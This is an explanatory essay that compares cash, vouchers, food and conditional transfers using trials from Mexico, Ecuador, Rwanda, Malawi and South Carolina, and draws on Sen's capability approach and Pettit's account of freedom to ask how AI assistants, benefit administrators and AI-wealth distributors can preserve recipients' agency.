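# Lessons from aid delivery for AI provision that preserves recipients' agency

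## Aid, agency and the ways AI can be a provider

Aid delivery means getting money, goods and services to people who need them. Governments do it through welfare and food programmes, and charities and international agencies do it in poor countries and after disasters. Economists have measured for decades how these transfers affect income, diet and health. There is less research on how they affect people's control over their own lives. That research is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems now advise people, carry out tasks for them and help to run public benefits, and because some people propose sharing the wealth that AI produces.

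A cash transfer is money given to a person or household. An in-kind transfer is aid in specific goods or services, such as sacks of maize, seed or a training course. A voucher falls between the two, because the holder can spend it only on certain goods or at certain sellers. A conditional cash transfer goes only to people who do something in return, such as keeping a child in school, while an unconditional one requires nothing. With a labelled cash transfer, the provider says what the money is for but does not require recipients to use it that way.

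Aid agencies long favoured giving goods and services that they had chosen themselves. Shapiro (2019), in *The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness*, a study of low-income households in rural Kenya, called the shift to cash a monumental change in the philosophy of aid, because it lets recipients meet their needs as they see them rather than as agencies do. Shapiro wrote that cash programmes had grown over three decades to reach roughly 700 million people. India, for example, switched a large cooking-fuel subsidy to direct payments.

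The choice between cash and commodity aid reflects an old argument. The economist Theodore Schultz held that traditional farmers are "poor but efficient", meaning that they allocate the little they have about as well as anyone could, so they should use cash where it does the most good. Behavioural economists reply that poor people are no less rational than rich people, but that poverty may make the same mistakes more damaging, which is a reason to shape what recipients do with aid. The argument remains unsettled, and commodity aid continues alongside cash.

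### Agency, well-being, autonomy and dignity

Even if the two camps agreed that a bag of seed and its value in cash always produced the same harvest, they could still disagree about who ought to choose. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, supplied the usual vocabulary for this disagreement in *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his 1984 Dewey Lectures. He argued that there are two perspectives on a person, well-being and agency, and that neither can be reduced to the other.

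Well-being is how well someone's own life goes. Sen's capability approach describes it through "functionings", the things a person manages to do or be (well fed, literate, able to get about), and "capabilities", the functionings she is able to achieve. Resources matter only for what they enable people to do or be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) illustrates this with a bicycle, which gives mobility only to someone who can ride and who lives where the roads are usable and custom allows her to ride.

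Agency is a person's ability to set goals she values and act on them, including some power over those who provide for her. The goals need not be good for her. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone exercises her agency by giving up a promising career to fight for global justice, even though the work is dangerous, brings no steady income and lowers her well-being. Autonomy is narrower and means making one's own decisions for one's own reasons. "Felt autonomy" is the autonomy people report in surveys.

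Dignity is harder to define. *What does 'Dignity' add to our understanding of development?* (Wein, 2018), a short essay by a behavioural researcher in Nairobi, distinguishes a merit-based sense, in which a ruler has dignity and could lose it, from a moral sense, in which everybody has it equally. In the moral sense, dignity entitles each person to respect, and bad treatment can violate it but not remove it. Both sides of the debate over cash aid appeal to dignity. Advocates call cash uniquely respectful because it gives recipients agency, while critics think it resembles Victorian alms-giving.

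Aid can affect a recipient's well-being, agency, autonomy and dignity in different ways. Shapiro's team gave some Kenyan families 25 vaccinated month-old chicks with a starter pack of feed, and gave others $120, the cost of the chicks, by mobile phone. Suppose a woman in one of these families has the settled aim of paying the school fees of her late sister's son, who lives elsewhere. With the chicks, her own children eat better and the household's well-being rises, but she is no closer to her goal unless she can sell the birds at a decent price. With the cash, she pays the fees and her agency grows, while the family eats as before. If her husband holds the phone instead, the household is just as rich, but she has gained nothing she can direct. If she keeps the phone but buys feed because a field officer visits every week and hints that good mothers do, the decision is formally hers but the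 reasons are the officer's, so her autonomy suffers. And if the officer scolds her in front of the neighbours, that offends her dignity, which a measure of the household's egg production would not show.

### Four ways provision can reduce agency

A provider can narrow people's options, put pressure on their choices, change their skills or their view of themselves, or leave them without power over the provider. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turned Sen's framework into a formal model for judging AI systems, and the model helps to locate each kind of damage. They write a person's functionings as

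$$b = f(x;\, s,\, c)$$

where $x$ stands for her resources, $s$ for the conditions of her society, $c$ for her own characteristics (strength, literacy) and $f$ for the way she uses what she has. Her freedom, $Q$, is the set of every $b$ she could reach by choosing among the resources and uses open to her. A further function, $v$, compares these possible lives by her own considered values, and $M(Q,v)$ is the set of reachable lives that no other reachable life beats.

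London and Heidari then lay down two necessary conditions for an acceptable intervention. It must leave the person at least one reachable life above a basic minimum of health, bodily safety, practical reason and the like. And if $Q'$ is her freedom afterwards,

$$\forall b \in M(Q,v)\ \ \exists b' \in Q' :\ v(b') \succeq v(b),$$

or in words, for each of her best lives before, there must be one afterwards that is at least as good by her own lights.

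This test can miss a loss of options. If one life ranks above all others for her and meets the minimum, a provider could remove every alternative and still satisfy both conditions. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, found the same gap in standard consumer theory, which values a set of affordable bundles only by the bundle the consumer picks, so removing the rest counts as no loss. Sen thought this was a mistake, or at least an unargued assumption that having a choice is worth nothing in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives the example of a person who fasts and a person who starves, who may be equally undernourished although only the one fasting could have eaten. Options still differ in value, and the same article notes that a tenth brand of washing powder is worth little compared with a vote.

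Pressure, by contrast, can leave every option formally open. On London and Heidari's account, one party coerces another by threatening to make her worse off unless she chooses as told, when it has no independent right to make her worse off. A party deceives her by shaping what she knows, for instance by hiding an option or misstating its drawbacks. The hard cases in aid depend on the baseline against which "worse off" is measured. If a family has no prior claim to a payment, an agency that offers it on condition of school attendance adds an option. If the family is entitled to the money, or has come to live on it, the same condition looks much more like a threat. In London and Heidari's online example, job openings migrate to a few platforms, which could then demand sensitive personal data from anyone who wants to see them.

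Skills and self-image belong to $c$ and $v$, and they change slowly. People learn to read by reading, so a helper who always does the reading keeps someone from acquiring the skill. Wants can shrink too. Sen (1985) argues in *The Standard of Living* that people at the bottom of a society come to lack the courage to want what others confidently want, and adjust their wishes to what they can expect to get. A provider that taught people to expect little could leave them very content. London and Heidari's formal test would not detect this, because they hold $v$ fixed for simplicity.

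The remaining kind of damage can occur even if recipients get everything they want. In *Capability and Freedom*, the political philosopher Pettit (2001) asked what it takes for a person's preference to be decisive. Getting what you prefer is not enough, because if it were, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Pettit made the same argument about favour. If it were enough to get your way only while a powerful person is well disposed to you, you could become free by learning to flatter them, which is absurd. You are therefore not free if your preferences count only while someone else allows it, however kind they are.

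The philosopher G. A. Cohen accused Sen of an "athletic" picture of life in which people fare well only through their own active effort. Pettit replies that people can be free while others do the work for them, as long as their own preferences control the outcome. Doctors who follow an unconscious patient's known wishes about treatment are serving her liberty. So a recipient can leave almost everything to a provider if the arrangement would change when it stopped suiting her. Pettit allows that independence from favour comes in degrees, and that where to draw the line is a matter of judgement.

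### Paternalism

Providers often restrict recipients out of good intentions, and philosophers have a fairly settled analysis of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, one party acts paternalistically towards another when it interferes with that person's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and only because it believes this will be good for them.

Aid does not clearly meet the first condition. The entry describes a father who doubts one child can manage money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, to spend in the child's interest. The child never had a legal claim to the money, so it is not obvious what liberty the father has interfered with. An agency that hands out seed instead of cash could make the same argument. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a wider definition, which includes interference with someone's decision-making and indifference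 to her preferences, as well as lack of consent. A seed programme that nobody discussed with the farmers fits this definition more easily. Motive also matters. An agency that ships grain because its donors grow it restricts recipients, perhaps just as tightly, without being paternalistic.

Paternalism can be soft or hard. John Stuart Mill gives the example of a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge, whom nobody can warn because they share no language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger, and would let him go on if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, explains that under the soft doctrine, interference is justifiable only when the person did not choose the action in a substantially voluntary way. An aid agency that delays a payment to warn a recipient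 about a known swindler is therefore practicing soft paternalism, while one that stops an informed adult from spending the money on a wedding is practicing hard paternalism.

Paternalistic providers also differ in whether they override people's means or their ends. "Weak" paternalists interfere only with means that would defeat the person's own goals, while "strong" paternalists also overrule the goals. The behavioural economists' case for steering is mostly for weak paternalism, since it appeals to goals that recipients have but fail to reach.

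London and Heidari think interfering with a competent adult is justified only if four conditions hold. They give the example of a friend who pulls you off a train you boarded by mistake while deep in conversation. The friend knows where you want to go, you are missing a fact that would change your choice, there is no time to tell you, and a tug on the arm is less of a burden than the trip downtown. A distant provider is most likely to fail the first condition, knowing what the other person wants, and London and Heidari expect misjudgements of other people's values to be common.

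### How studies measure agency

The most direct way to measure recipients' agency is to ask them about it. Shapiro combined answers to several survey questions into an autonomy index, on which cash recipients scored higher than people who got goods or training. Shapiro also asked whether recipients thought the charity trusted them and treated them as individuals. Wein, who worked at the same research centre, complained that programmes hardly ever ask such questions, although donors tend to fund only what they can measure. Any such index has a weakness that Sen described, which is that people who have learnt to expect no say may report that they have enough. A high score on its own therefore means little, but a rise in the score is still informative when a study assigns aid at random, because the groups should start out about equally resigned.

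Household surveys instead record who decides about large purchases, health care or visits to relatives. This measures power more directly than asking people how they feel, but the answers can be misleading. A woman may decide everything alone because her husband has left, and "we decide together" can describe either a real discussion or one person announcing a decision. The questions also cover only power within the family, not power over the aid agency.

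Stated valuations measure how much people want something. Shapiro asked each respondent how much cash would leave them as well off as the chicks, the farm inputs or the training. An earlier exercise had suggested that this simple question was about as reliable as more elaborate techniques. But Sen insists that wanting something is not the same as valuing it, and the answer also depends on how short of money someone is that week. A family with a debt due tomorrow might name a much lower sum for the chicks than it would after the harvest.

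That leaves behaviour, such as what people buy, whether they take up an offer, and whether they complain or walk away. Economists like it because they can observe it. Sen objects in *The Standard of Living* that this confuses choosing with benefiting, since people also choose things for the sake of a great-aunt or a football team. This is less of a problem for measuring agency, which includes pursuing goals beyond one's own welfare. The bigger problem is that a choice does not reveal the alternatives. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but only the first could have eaten. Sometimes one can infer the alternatives. Sen accepted life expectancy as a rough measure of freedom because nearly everyone who has the option of living longer takes it. Few of the options that aid opens up are so widely wanted, so when people don't take one, we usually can't infer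 that they lacked it.

None of these measures directly shows whether recipients could refuse the aid, contest a decision or replace the provider, so researchers have to ask about that separately.

### Three roles for AI

An AI system can be an assistant that advises a person and acts for her. London and Heidari imagine one that plans meals and keeps track of the shopping for an older adult in the early stages of cognitive decline, so that she can keep living independently. They contrast this with a smart speaker that saves someone from picking up a phone to play music. Both add an option, but in most lives only the meal planner advances something the person cares about, which is what London and Heidari require of assistance. They also point out that once someone relies on a system for things that matter, its errors become serious, even if the task seemed mundane at first. Pressure and loss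 of skill are the obvious risks in this role, because the assistant is present while the person is making up her mind.

AI can also administer benefits, by sorting applications, flagging suspected fraud or setting payments on an agency's behalf. The recipient is then not a user of the AI. London and Heidari's closest case is a screening program that rejects the application of a job-seeker who may not know the program exists. She cannot switch to a rival product, and she would struggle to appeal against a decision without knowing what made it. The main worry here is recipients' lack of power over the provider.

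Finally, AI can produce wealth for others to share as income, services, computing power or capital. The provider here is the company or government that owns or taxes the systems, and recipients need never deal with an AI. The choice between cash and goods applies almost unchanged. So does Pettit's question about favour, because people are in a weaker position when a company can stop their payments at will than when they can claim them by right. One company could also fill more than one role, and someone who depended on it for both advice and income would have to be more careful about challenging it on either.

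## Giving cash, vouchers or goods

Economists tend to assume that recipients prefer cash to goods of the same value. The argument for this also shows when the choice makes no difference.

### The budget model

Suppose a household has income $m$, which it divides between food, at price $p$ per unit, and everything else. Let $f$ be the units of food it consumes and $z$ its spending on everything else. With a cash transfer of $T$, it can afford any combination such that

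$$pf + z \le m + T.$$

Now suppose the household gets $g$ units of food worth the same amount, so that $pg = T$, and cannot resell them. Its total resources are the same, but there is a second constraint:

$$pf + z \le m + T \quad\text{and}\quad f \ge g.$$

A household given cash can afford everything that a household given food can, and more, because the household given food can never spend more than $m$ on other things. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a paper on automation and access to goods, makes the same comparison but adds a point in favour of goods. If the aim is to guarantee everyone $g$ units, handing out exactly $g$ uses the fewest resources. Cash may miss that target because some people will prefer to buy something else.

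The second constraint matters only if the household would have chosen less than $g$. An in-kind transfer is "inframarginal" if it is no larger than the amount the recipient would have consumed if given its value in cash. Suppose a family with $160 in cash would spend $80 on food. If it instead has $100 and a $60 food parcel, it buys $20 of food and spends the other $80 as it likes, so it ends up with the same things. Cunha (2012) points out in *Testing Paternalism* that the right comparison is with what the family would buy after getting the cash. A parcel can exceed what a family used to eat and still be inframarginal, because families buy more food when they have more money.

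An inframarginal parcel, which holds no more of a good than the household would have bought with cash, removes only options the household would not have taken. In the budget model, this is no loss, which is the assumption Sen objected to in consumer theory.

### What a $60 parcel is worth

Suppose a household has $100 and always spends 30% of its resources on food. Economists represent such preferences with the utility function $f^{0.3}z^{0.7}$, where $f$ is now the dollar value of the food. With $60 in cash, the household would spend $48 on food and $112 on other things. With a $60 parcel that it can't resell, it has $60 of food and $100 for other things. The parcel's value to the household is the cash transfer $T$ that would leave it equally well off:

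$$\big(0.3(100+T)\big)^{0.3}\big(0.7(100+T)\big)^{0.7} = 60^{0.3}\times 100^{0.7}.$$

The left side simplifies to $0.543(100+T)$ and the right side is 85.8, so $100+T$ is about 158 and the parcel is worth about $58 to the household. The household has $12 more food than it would have chosen, but this loses it only $2 in value.

The result is very different for a good that takes 5% of the budget, such as cooking oil. With $160 in cash, the household would buy $8 of oil, but the parcel gives it $60 of oil. The same steps give $0.820(100+T) = 97.5$, so the parcel is worth about $19 to the household, and more than two thirds of the $60 the provider spent is wasted on that measure. With these preferences, a $60 parcel is inframarginal only if the good takes at least 37.5% of the budget, since 37.5% of $160 is $60.

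Resale changes these numbers. If the household can sell the oil at the full market price, the parcel is as good as $60 in cash. If buyers pay half price, the household keeps $13 of oil and sells the other $47 for $23.50, which makes the parcel worth about $35. The household with too much food wouldn't sell at half price, because it would need more than about 71 cents on the dollar. So resale helps most when the provider has most badly misjudged what recipients want, though it also defeats the purpose of a provider who wanted them to consume the good.

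A voucher adds the same kind of constraint, but applies it to a list of goods. A voucher for any food is more likely to be inframarginal than a sack of lentils of the same value, because most households spend much more on food than on lentils. The model applies to anything recipients can't resell, including an allowance of computing power.

### Food and health in Mexico and Ecuador

Cunha tested the model using an experiment in the Mexican government's food programme for poor villages. The government randomly assigned about 200 villages to receive boxes of food, cash or nothing. Each box held ten foods chosen by nutritionists, including corn flour, beans, rice and fortified powdered milk. The cash was 150 pesos a month (about $15), the wholesale cost of a box to the government. The same food would have cost about 205 pesos in local shops, so Cunha scaled up the estimated effects of the cash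 to compare transfers of equal value.

Nearly every household that got cash spent more on food than the box was worth, so the box was inframarginal for food as a whole. As the model predicts, total food consumption rose by similar amounts, about 50 pesos per person per month with the box and 46 with cash of equal value. The difference could easily be due to chance.

If given cash instead, 90% of households would have consumed less powdered milk than the box held, but only 10% would have consumed fewer beans. By value, about 62% of the box exceeded what households with cash chose to consume of those items. About 35% of the box's value didn't appear in recipients' reported consumption, perhaps because they stored it, sold it or gave it away. The difference between these two shares, about 28% of the box's value, is Cunha's estimate of how far the box shifted consumption towards the foods the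 government chose. Recipients of the box also compensated, for example by drinking less liquid milk. Households with cash increased their spending on fruit and vegetables by nearly twice as much as those with the box.

More children in the box villages than in the cash villages reached the recommended intake of iron (by 11 percentage points) and zinc (by 9 points), though this comparison does not adjust for the box's higher value. After about a year of aid, children in the box villages had gained about two thirds of a centimetre more in height, a borderline result, and there was no clear difference in weight, sickness or anaemia. Delivering food cost more than delivering cash, by at least 18% of the value of the transfer.

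A later follow-up, described in the World Bank review *Cash or In-Kind Transfers* (2024), is less favourable to cash. Four to ten years later, children from the cash villages scored 0.14 to 0.19 standard deviations lower on tests than children from villages that had received nothing. Scores in the food villages did not fall. Both transfers had increased child labour, and the review's suggested explanation is that the extra iron and zinc protected children who got the food. This is speculative, but the result is a reason not to judge transfers by what families buy in the first year.

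*Cash, food, or vouchers?* (Hidrobo, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial that also tested vouchers. The World Food Programme, the United Nations' food aid agency, gave Colombian refugees and poor Ecuadorians in seven towns six monthly transfers worth $40 each, about a tenth of a typical household's monthly consumption. The researchers randomly assigned neighbourhoods to aid or a comparison group, then randomly assigned areas within the aid neighbourhoods to cash, vouchers or food. Recipients could spend the vouchers only at certain supermarkets, on foods from an approved list of nutritious items, while those assigned to food received rice, lentils, oil and canned sardines. All recipients had to attend nutrition classes, so the trial can't show what the transfers would have done without the classes.

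| Result in Ecuador | Cash | Voucher | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in value of food consumed | 14% | 15% | 20% |
| Rise in calories | 12% | 18% | 21% |
| Rise in a score for diet quality and variety | 11% | 16% | 12% |
| Delivery cost per $40 transfer | $2.99 | $3.27 | $11.46 |
| Recipients who did not want the same form again | 9% | 31% | 28% |

Hidrobo and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the effects of cash, vouchers and food on the value of food consumed. Food increased calories significantly more than cash did, and vouchers raised the diet score the most. An agency that cared only about diet variety would have a decent case for vouchers, which cost only slightly more to deliver than cash. The case for food is weaker, because the agency in the study also paid $46.76 to buy each $40 ration. Each food transfer cost about $58 in total, compared with $43 for cash or vouchers.

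Recipients had their own reasons to like cash. They spent about 45 minutes travelling and waiting to collect it, half as long as for vouchers or food. They also borrowed about $52 less over the six months, which may partly explain why their food consumption rose a little less. A family can use cash directly to avoid a loan, which it can't do with a sack of lentils, and measures of diet don't capture that benefit.

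The World Bank review of more than ten countries concludes that cash generally does better than goods or vouchers, but that no form is best everywhere. In one programme in Niger, food improved diets more than cash, though each delivery cost $12.91 for food and $4.00 for cash. In another, during the hungry season, cash plus a nutritional supplement for young children halved moderate malnutrition compared with either one alone. In Pakistan, vouchers for fresh food were followed by lower haemoglobin levels in children, possibly because the approved shops had a poor selection. Shopkeepers also reportedly overcharged. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, cash was safer than vouchers, partly because people could hide it more easily.

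### Comparing a programme with its cost in cash

Food is easy to price, but it's much harder to say how much cash would be a fair alternative to a programme of classes, clinics and savings groups. A "cash benchmark" compares a programme with giving recipients its full cost in cash, including overheads. In *Cash versus Kind*, McIntosh and Zeitlin (2023) developed a method for making this comparison exactly and applied it to Gikuriro, a child nutrition programme in Rwanda. Gikuriro combined lessons on nutrition, farming and hygiene with savings groups and some seed and livestock.

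The problem was that nobody knows precisely what a programme costs until it's over. McIntosh and Zeitlin therefore randomly assigned villages to several sizes of cash transfer, three near the expected cost of Gikuriro and one much larger. Once they knew the actual cost, they could estimate what a transfer of exactly that cost would have done. In simplified form, they estimated

$$Y = \alpha + \delta_T A + \delta_G G + \gamma\tau,$$

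where $Y$ is an outcome such as consumption, $A$ is 1 for households in villages assigned to either kind of aid, and $G$ is 1 for those assigned to Gikuriro. The last variable, $\tau$, is how much more or less a cash transfer cost than Gikuriro, and it is zero for households not assigned to cash. Then $\delta_T$ is the effect of cash at exactly Gikuriro's cost, and $\delta_G$ is how much better or worse Gikuriro did than that.

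The study covered 248 villages. Gikuriro cost $142 for each household that took part, or about $124 for each eligible household, because some eligible households did not take part. A household that joined every activity received training and inputs worth about $70, of which only $5 was materials. Neither Gikuriro nor cash of the same cost clearly improved diets, child growth or anaemia within a year. However, the study estimated that households in the Gikuriro villages consumed about 19% less than they would have with cash of the same cost. The cash reduced debt and increased assets, while Gikuriro increased savings.

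Compared with cash, Gikuriro left households with about $28 less consumption a month, $8 more debt and $19 more savings. That looks like a poor trade. The savings groups paid about 5% interest a year, while small loans cost about 22% and informal loans could cost over 60%, so paying off debt first often made more sense.

The large transfer, which cost $517 per eligible household, did much more. Consumption and assets rose, diets became about 12% more varied, and children's height and weight for their age improved slightly. Child deaths fell too, but there were so few (2 among 1,200 children, compared with 13 among 2,596 in villages without aid) that I wouldn't rely much on this result.

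The comparison has limits. Households had been receiving cash for about twelve months when the researchers measured the results, but Gikuriro had been running for only eight or nine. Its investments in local health services could also pay off later. On the other hand, cash spreads over so many purposes that a study looking at one outcome is likely to understate its value. McIntosh and Zeitlin argue that the benchmark is most useful for showing what recipients themselves want to change. An agency that pursues something else should then be able to explain why recipients would not reach the best outcome on their own. (The cash in Rwanda was not a perfectly neutral test of this, because it came with a flyer about child nutrition.)

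### Temptation goods

One common explanation is that people will spend cash on "temptation goods", such as alcohol and drugs, which they enjoy now but which harm them later. The best evidence for this concern comes from South Carolina, where *Paternalistic Social Assistance* (Chorniy, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2025) compared two American benefits using records from 1998 to 2019. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) pays cash to poor people who are elderly or disabled. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, provides money that people can spend only on food.

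The study relied on payment dates. SSI normally arrives on the first of the month, while the date for SNAP depended on the last digit of a person's case number, which is effectively random. In the week after SSI arrived, emergency visits related to drugs or alcohol rose by 20–30%, or roughly five extra visits per 10,000 people. These visits did not change after SNAP arrived. SSI payments are about four times as large as SNAP payments, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that, and among people who received both benefits.

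Cash lets people buy medicine as well as drugs and alcohol. Recipients started 20–40% more new prescriptions in the week after SSI arrived, and again there was no such change after SNAP. Even a co-payment of about $3 seems to have made some of them wait until the money came.

About 60% of the increase in emergency visits came from the roughly 13% of SSI recipients who had previously made an emergency visit for mental illness or substance use. Replacing everyone's cash with food would therefore restrict a large majority to protect a minority.

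These results are hard to explain with the budget model. Most SNAP recipients spend more on food than they get in benefits, so SNAP should work like cash. Chorniy and colleagues explain the difference by "mental accounting", meaning that people treat SNAP as food money even though they could cut their other food spending and use the savings for anything. A simpler explanation is that people have no cash left when SNAP arrives, so it can't free up cash for other spending. The researchers doubt that this fully explains the results, because they also found no effect among people who received SNAP soon after their SSI payment. But the study observed changes within a month, and estimating the effects of permanently replacing cash with food would require a further model.

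Evidence from poorer countries gives less reason for concern. In Mexico, Cunha found that neither cash nor food boxes significantly raised spending on alcohol or tobacco. Only 5% of households reported any alcohol, and the woman who usually answered the survey may not have known what other people drank. But households' other reported purchases accounted for more than the whole transfer, so they probably spent little of it on unreported alcohol. In Rwanda, *Cash versus Kind* (2021), an earlier version of the benchmarking paper, tested whether people with self-control problems did better with Gikuriro than with cash, and found no sign that they did.

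The findings from Mexico and South Carolina are compatible. The Mexican finding is about average spending in poor villages, where a survey could easily miss a change among a few heavy drinkers. In South Carolina, the finding was about medical emergencies among elderly and disabled people, some of whom had a history of addiction. Cunha cautions that the Mexican result may not apply to cities, where temptation goods are easier to find. A government can respond to a specific problem while still giving cash, as Brazil did when it banned the use of its cash-transfer cards for online betting.

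### How a planner might mix cash and food

Chorniy and colleagues also ask how much of a fixed budget a paternalistic government should give as food benefits. In their model, a person maximises

$$U = U_1 + \beta U_2 - \kappa\big[(\phi y + b) - F\big]^2.$$

Here $U_1$ is her satisfaction now, including any from temptation goods, and $U_2$ is her satisfaction later, including the harm those goods do. She gives the future its full weight if $\beta$ is 1, and has a self-control problem if it is lower. The last term represents mental accounting. She receives $y$ in cash and $b$ in food benefits, and feels she ought to spend all of $b$ and a share $\phi$ of $y$ on food. She feels worse the further her food spending $F$ is from that target, and $\kappa$ measures how much this bothers her.

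The planner chooses $y$ and $b$, knowing how she will respond, but judges the result by $U_1 + U_2$, which reflects her long-term interests and leaves out the discomfort of mental accounting. The best policy is all cash if she has no self-control problem. Otherwise, it always includes some food benefits, and more as the problem gets worse. Strong mental accounting reduces the amount needed, because even a small food benefit then shifts her spending. The planner can keep the benefit inframarginal, so that it steers her spending without ruling out anything she would have bought with cash.

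That is a reasonable argument for some food aid, but for much less than SNAP provides. With plausible values, including $\beta = 0.7$, the best level of SNAP is 9–12% of a household's food spending, while the actual level is about 40%. To justify the actual level, people would have to consume about thirty times as much of the temptation goods as the planner thinks best. Chorniy and colleagues conclude that, by this standard, SNAP is overly paternalistic.

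The case also depends on which recipients mentally set SNAP aside as food money. If people with self-control problems do this, SNAP helps them without changing what everyone else buys. A mix of cash and food benefits can then be better than a tax on temptation goods, which would also fall on people who consume them without a self-control problem. If only people with good self-control treat SNAP this way, it distorts the spending of people who don't need the help, and the best amount of SNAP in the calibrated model is zero. Chorniy and colleagues know of little evidence on which is closer to the truth.

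A deeper difficulty is whether the planner's standard matches the person's own goals. Applying it is weak paternalism if she wishes she drank less, but if she has thought about it and wants to drink, the planner is overruling her goals. Emergency visits alone can't show which is the case. Under the model, a planner who simply wants people to eat more than they choose to should still provide some food benefits, but that is strong paternalism and needs a separate defence. Real providers often have more mixed motives than either kind of planner.

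### Why many Ethiopians preferred food

Ethiopia's main safety-net programme makes most of its payments in cash, but most recipients said they would prefer to be paid partly or entirely in food, even though food took more time to collect. Hirvonen and Hoddinott report this in a World Bank working paper that uses several years of surveys. The share who wanted only cash was never above 17%.

A major reason is price risk, which the simple budget model leaves out by assuming a single known price. Suppose grain costs $1 a kilogram, so a 60-kilogram sack is worth $60. If the price doubles, $60 in cash buys only 30 kilograms, but the sack feeds the family for just as long. By giving food, the agency has in effect insured the family against rising prices. More Ethiopians wanted food when prices were high, while households with more secure food supplies, or closer to markets and banks, were more likely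 to want cash.

An agency could offer similar protection by raising cash payments along with the price of grain, while leaving recipients free to choose what to buy. This would work only where there is grain to buy. McIntosh and Zeitlin interpret the Ethiopian preference partly as a response to missing markets in times of shortage, when money might be of little use in a remote village. The Ecuadorian trial took place in towns with well-functioning food markets, which may help explain why cash recipients there were rarely dissatisfied.

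Hirvonen and Hoddinott also found hints that some people wanted food to help them control their spending. In a US survey cited by Chorniy and colleagues, about a quarter of respondents below the poverty line preferred goods to the same value in cash, and self-control was the most common reason they gave. Giving food to these people is hardly paternalistic, since they have asked for the restriction, but that doesn't mean an agency should impose it on people who haven't.

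### What transfers do to local prices

Large programmes can change prices. Cash increases demand, so prices rise if traders can't easily bring in more goods. Recipients then get less for their money, and neighbours who received nothing also pay more, although local farmers with food to sell may gain. Food aid makes recipients richer too, but it also adds to the local supply, so it tends to lower the price of the foods in the parcel. This helps buyers but hurts anyone selling those foods.

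Cunha and the economists Giacomo De Giorgi and Seema Jayachandran measured these effects in the Mexican experiment. Prices did not rise in the cash villages, while the foods in the box became 3–4% cheaper in villages that received it. Cunha describes the overall price effects as modest, worth about 5% of the transfer. The effects may be worse in other markets. McIntosh and Zeitlin cite research in which cash raised food prices, harming people outside the programme.

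They also argue that comparisons of programmes should count non-recipients, citing an experiment in Kenya by Dennis Egger and co-authors on how cash transfers affect the wider local economy. Most trials are too small to do this. In the Ecuadorian towns, for instance, only about 2% of the population received aid, so Hidrobo and colleagues expected little effect on prices. Their trial shows what people did with $40 at existing prices, which a programme that paid everyone in town might have changed.

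## Attaching conditions or labels to a transfer

Conditional cash transfers let people spend the money however they like but use it to steer something else, such as whether their children go to school. Akresh, de Walque and Kazianga (2013), in *Cash Transfers and Child Schooling*, count eighteen countries in Latin America and the Caribbean that had such programmes by 2011, with about 135 million beneficiaries. Labelled transfers aim to steer people more gently.

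### A condition as a change in price

Suppose schooling costs a family $c$ in fees and lost earnings, and an agency offers the family $T$. Unconditional cash makes the family richer by $T$, but schooling still costs $c$. If the agency pays only when the child attends school, the net cost of schooling falls to $c-T$.

Let $m$ be the family's income, $u$ the value it gets from money to spend, and $v$ the value the parents place on schooling itself. They send the child to school if

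$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{no aid:}\quad & v \ge u(m)-u(m-c)\\
\text{unconditional cash:}\quad & v \ge u(m+T)-u(m+T-c)\\
\text{conditional cash:}\quad & v \ge u(m)-u(m+T-c).
\end{aligned}
$$

The right-hand side is what the family gives up by choosing school. Unconditional cash lowers it only because losing $c$ matters less to a richer family. A condition lowers it by a further $u(m+T)-u(m)$, the full value of the transfer to a family that keeps its child at home.

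Take $m=100$, $c=20$ and $T=10$, and let $u$ be the logarithm, so that an extra dollar matters less to richer families. Without aid, $v$ must be at least 0.223. Unconditional cash reduces this to 0.201 and conditional cash to 0.105, so the condition makes the transfer about five times as effective at getting children into school. But under the condition, a family with an income of only 40 needs $v$ to be at least 0.288, more than the richer family needs without aid. The poorest families, who need the money most, are therefore the least likely to comply.

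A condition is harsher in this respect than aid in kind, because a household that fails a condition loses the whole transfer, while one that gets too much cooking oil at least keeps the oil. Akresh and colleagues add that families who comply only because of the condition would, by their own judgement, be better off with the same cash and no condition. These families still prefer complying to getting no aid.

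Now imagine an agency that offers $10 a month to each of 100 families with one child.

| Families | Number | Unconditional cash | Conditional cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose school without aid | 50 | School, $10 | School, $10 |
| Need only the extra money | 10 | School, $10 | School, $10 |
| Respond only to the condition | 10 | No school, $10 | School, $10 |
| Do not comply | 30 | No school, $10 | No school, $0 |

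Unconditional cash costs $1,000 a month and puts 10 extra children in school, or $100 per child. Conditional cash costs $700 and puts 20 extra children in school, or $35 per child. Conditional cash looks nearly three times as cost-effective, but much of the saving comes from paying nothing to 30 families. Three families lose their money for every child who attends only because of the condition. Another 60 families have to prove attendance every month even though the condition doesn't change what they do.

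### Schoolgirls in Malawi

*Cash or Condition?* (Baird, McIntosh and Özler, 2011) reported the first randomised experiment to compare conditional cash, unconditional cash and no cash. It covered 2,284 girls and young women in Malawi's Zomba district who were aged 13 to 22, had never married and were in school at the start. The researchers randomly assigned areas to the three groups, which placed 506 participants in the conditional group, 283 in the unconditional group and 1,495 in the group that got no cash.

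For two years, parents received $4 to $10 a month and the girls received $1 to $5, with each girl's amount set by public lottery. The average total of $10 was nearly a tenth of what a typical household consumed. In the conditional group, staff checked attendance every month and withheld the next payment from any girl who had attended less than 80% of school days. Payments resumed if her attendance recovered.

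Unconditional cash reduced dropout only 43% as much as conditional cash did. Girls in the conditional group who stayed enrolled also attended about ten more days of school in 2009 than those who got nothing, and scored modestly higher on an English reading test than girls who got unconditional cash.

The researchers would have reached the opposite conclusion about dropout if they had relied on the girls' own reports, which suggested that unconditional cash kept them enrolled for longer than conditional cash did. Their teachers disagreed, and the attendance registers supported the teachers. Of the girls without aid who said they were enrolled in the middle of 2009, 17% had not attended at all that term. Girls with unconditional cash overstated their enrolment just as often, while girls with conditional cash did so less than half as often, presumably because they knew that someone was checking.

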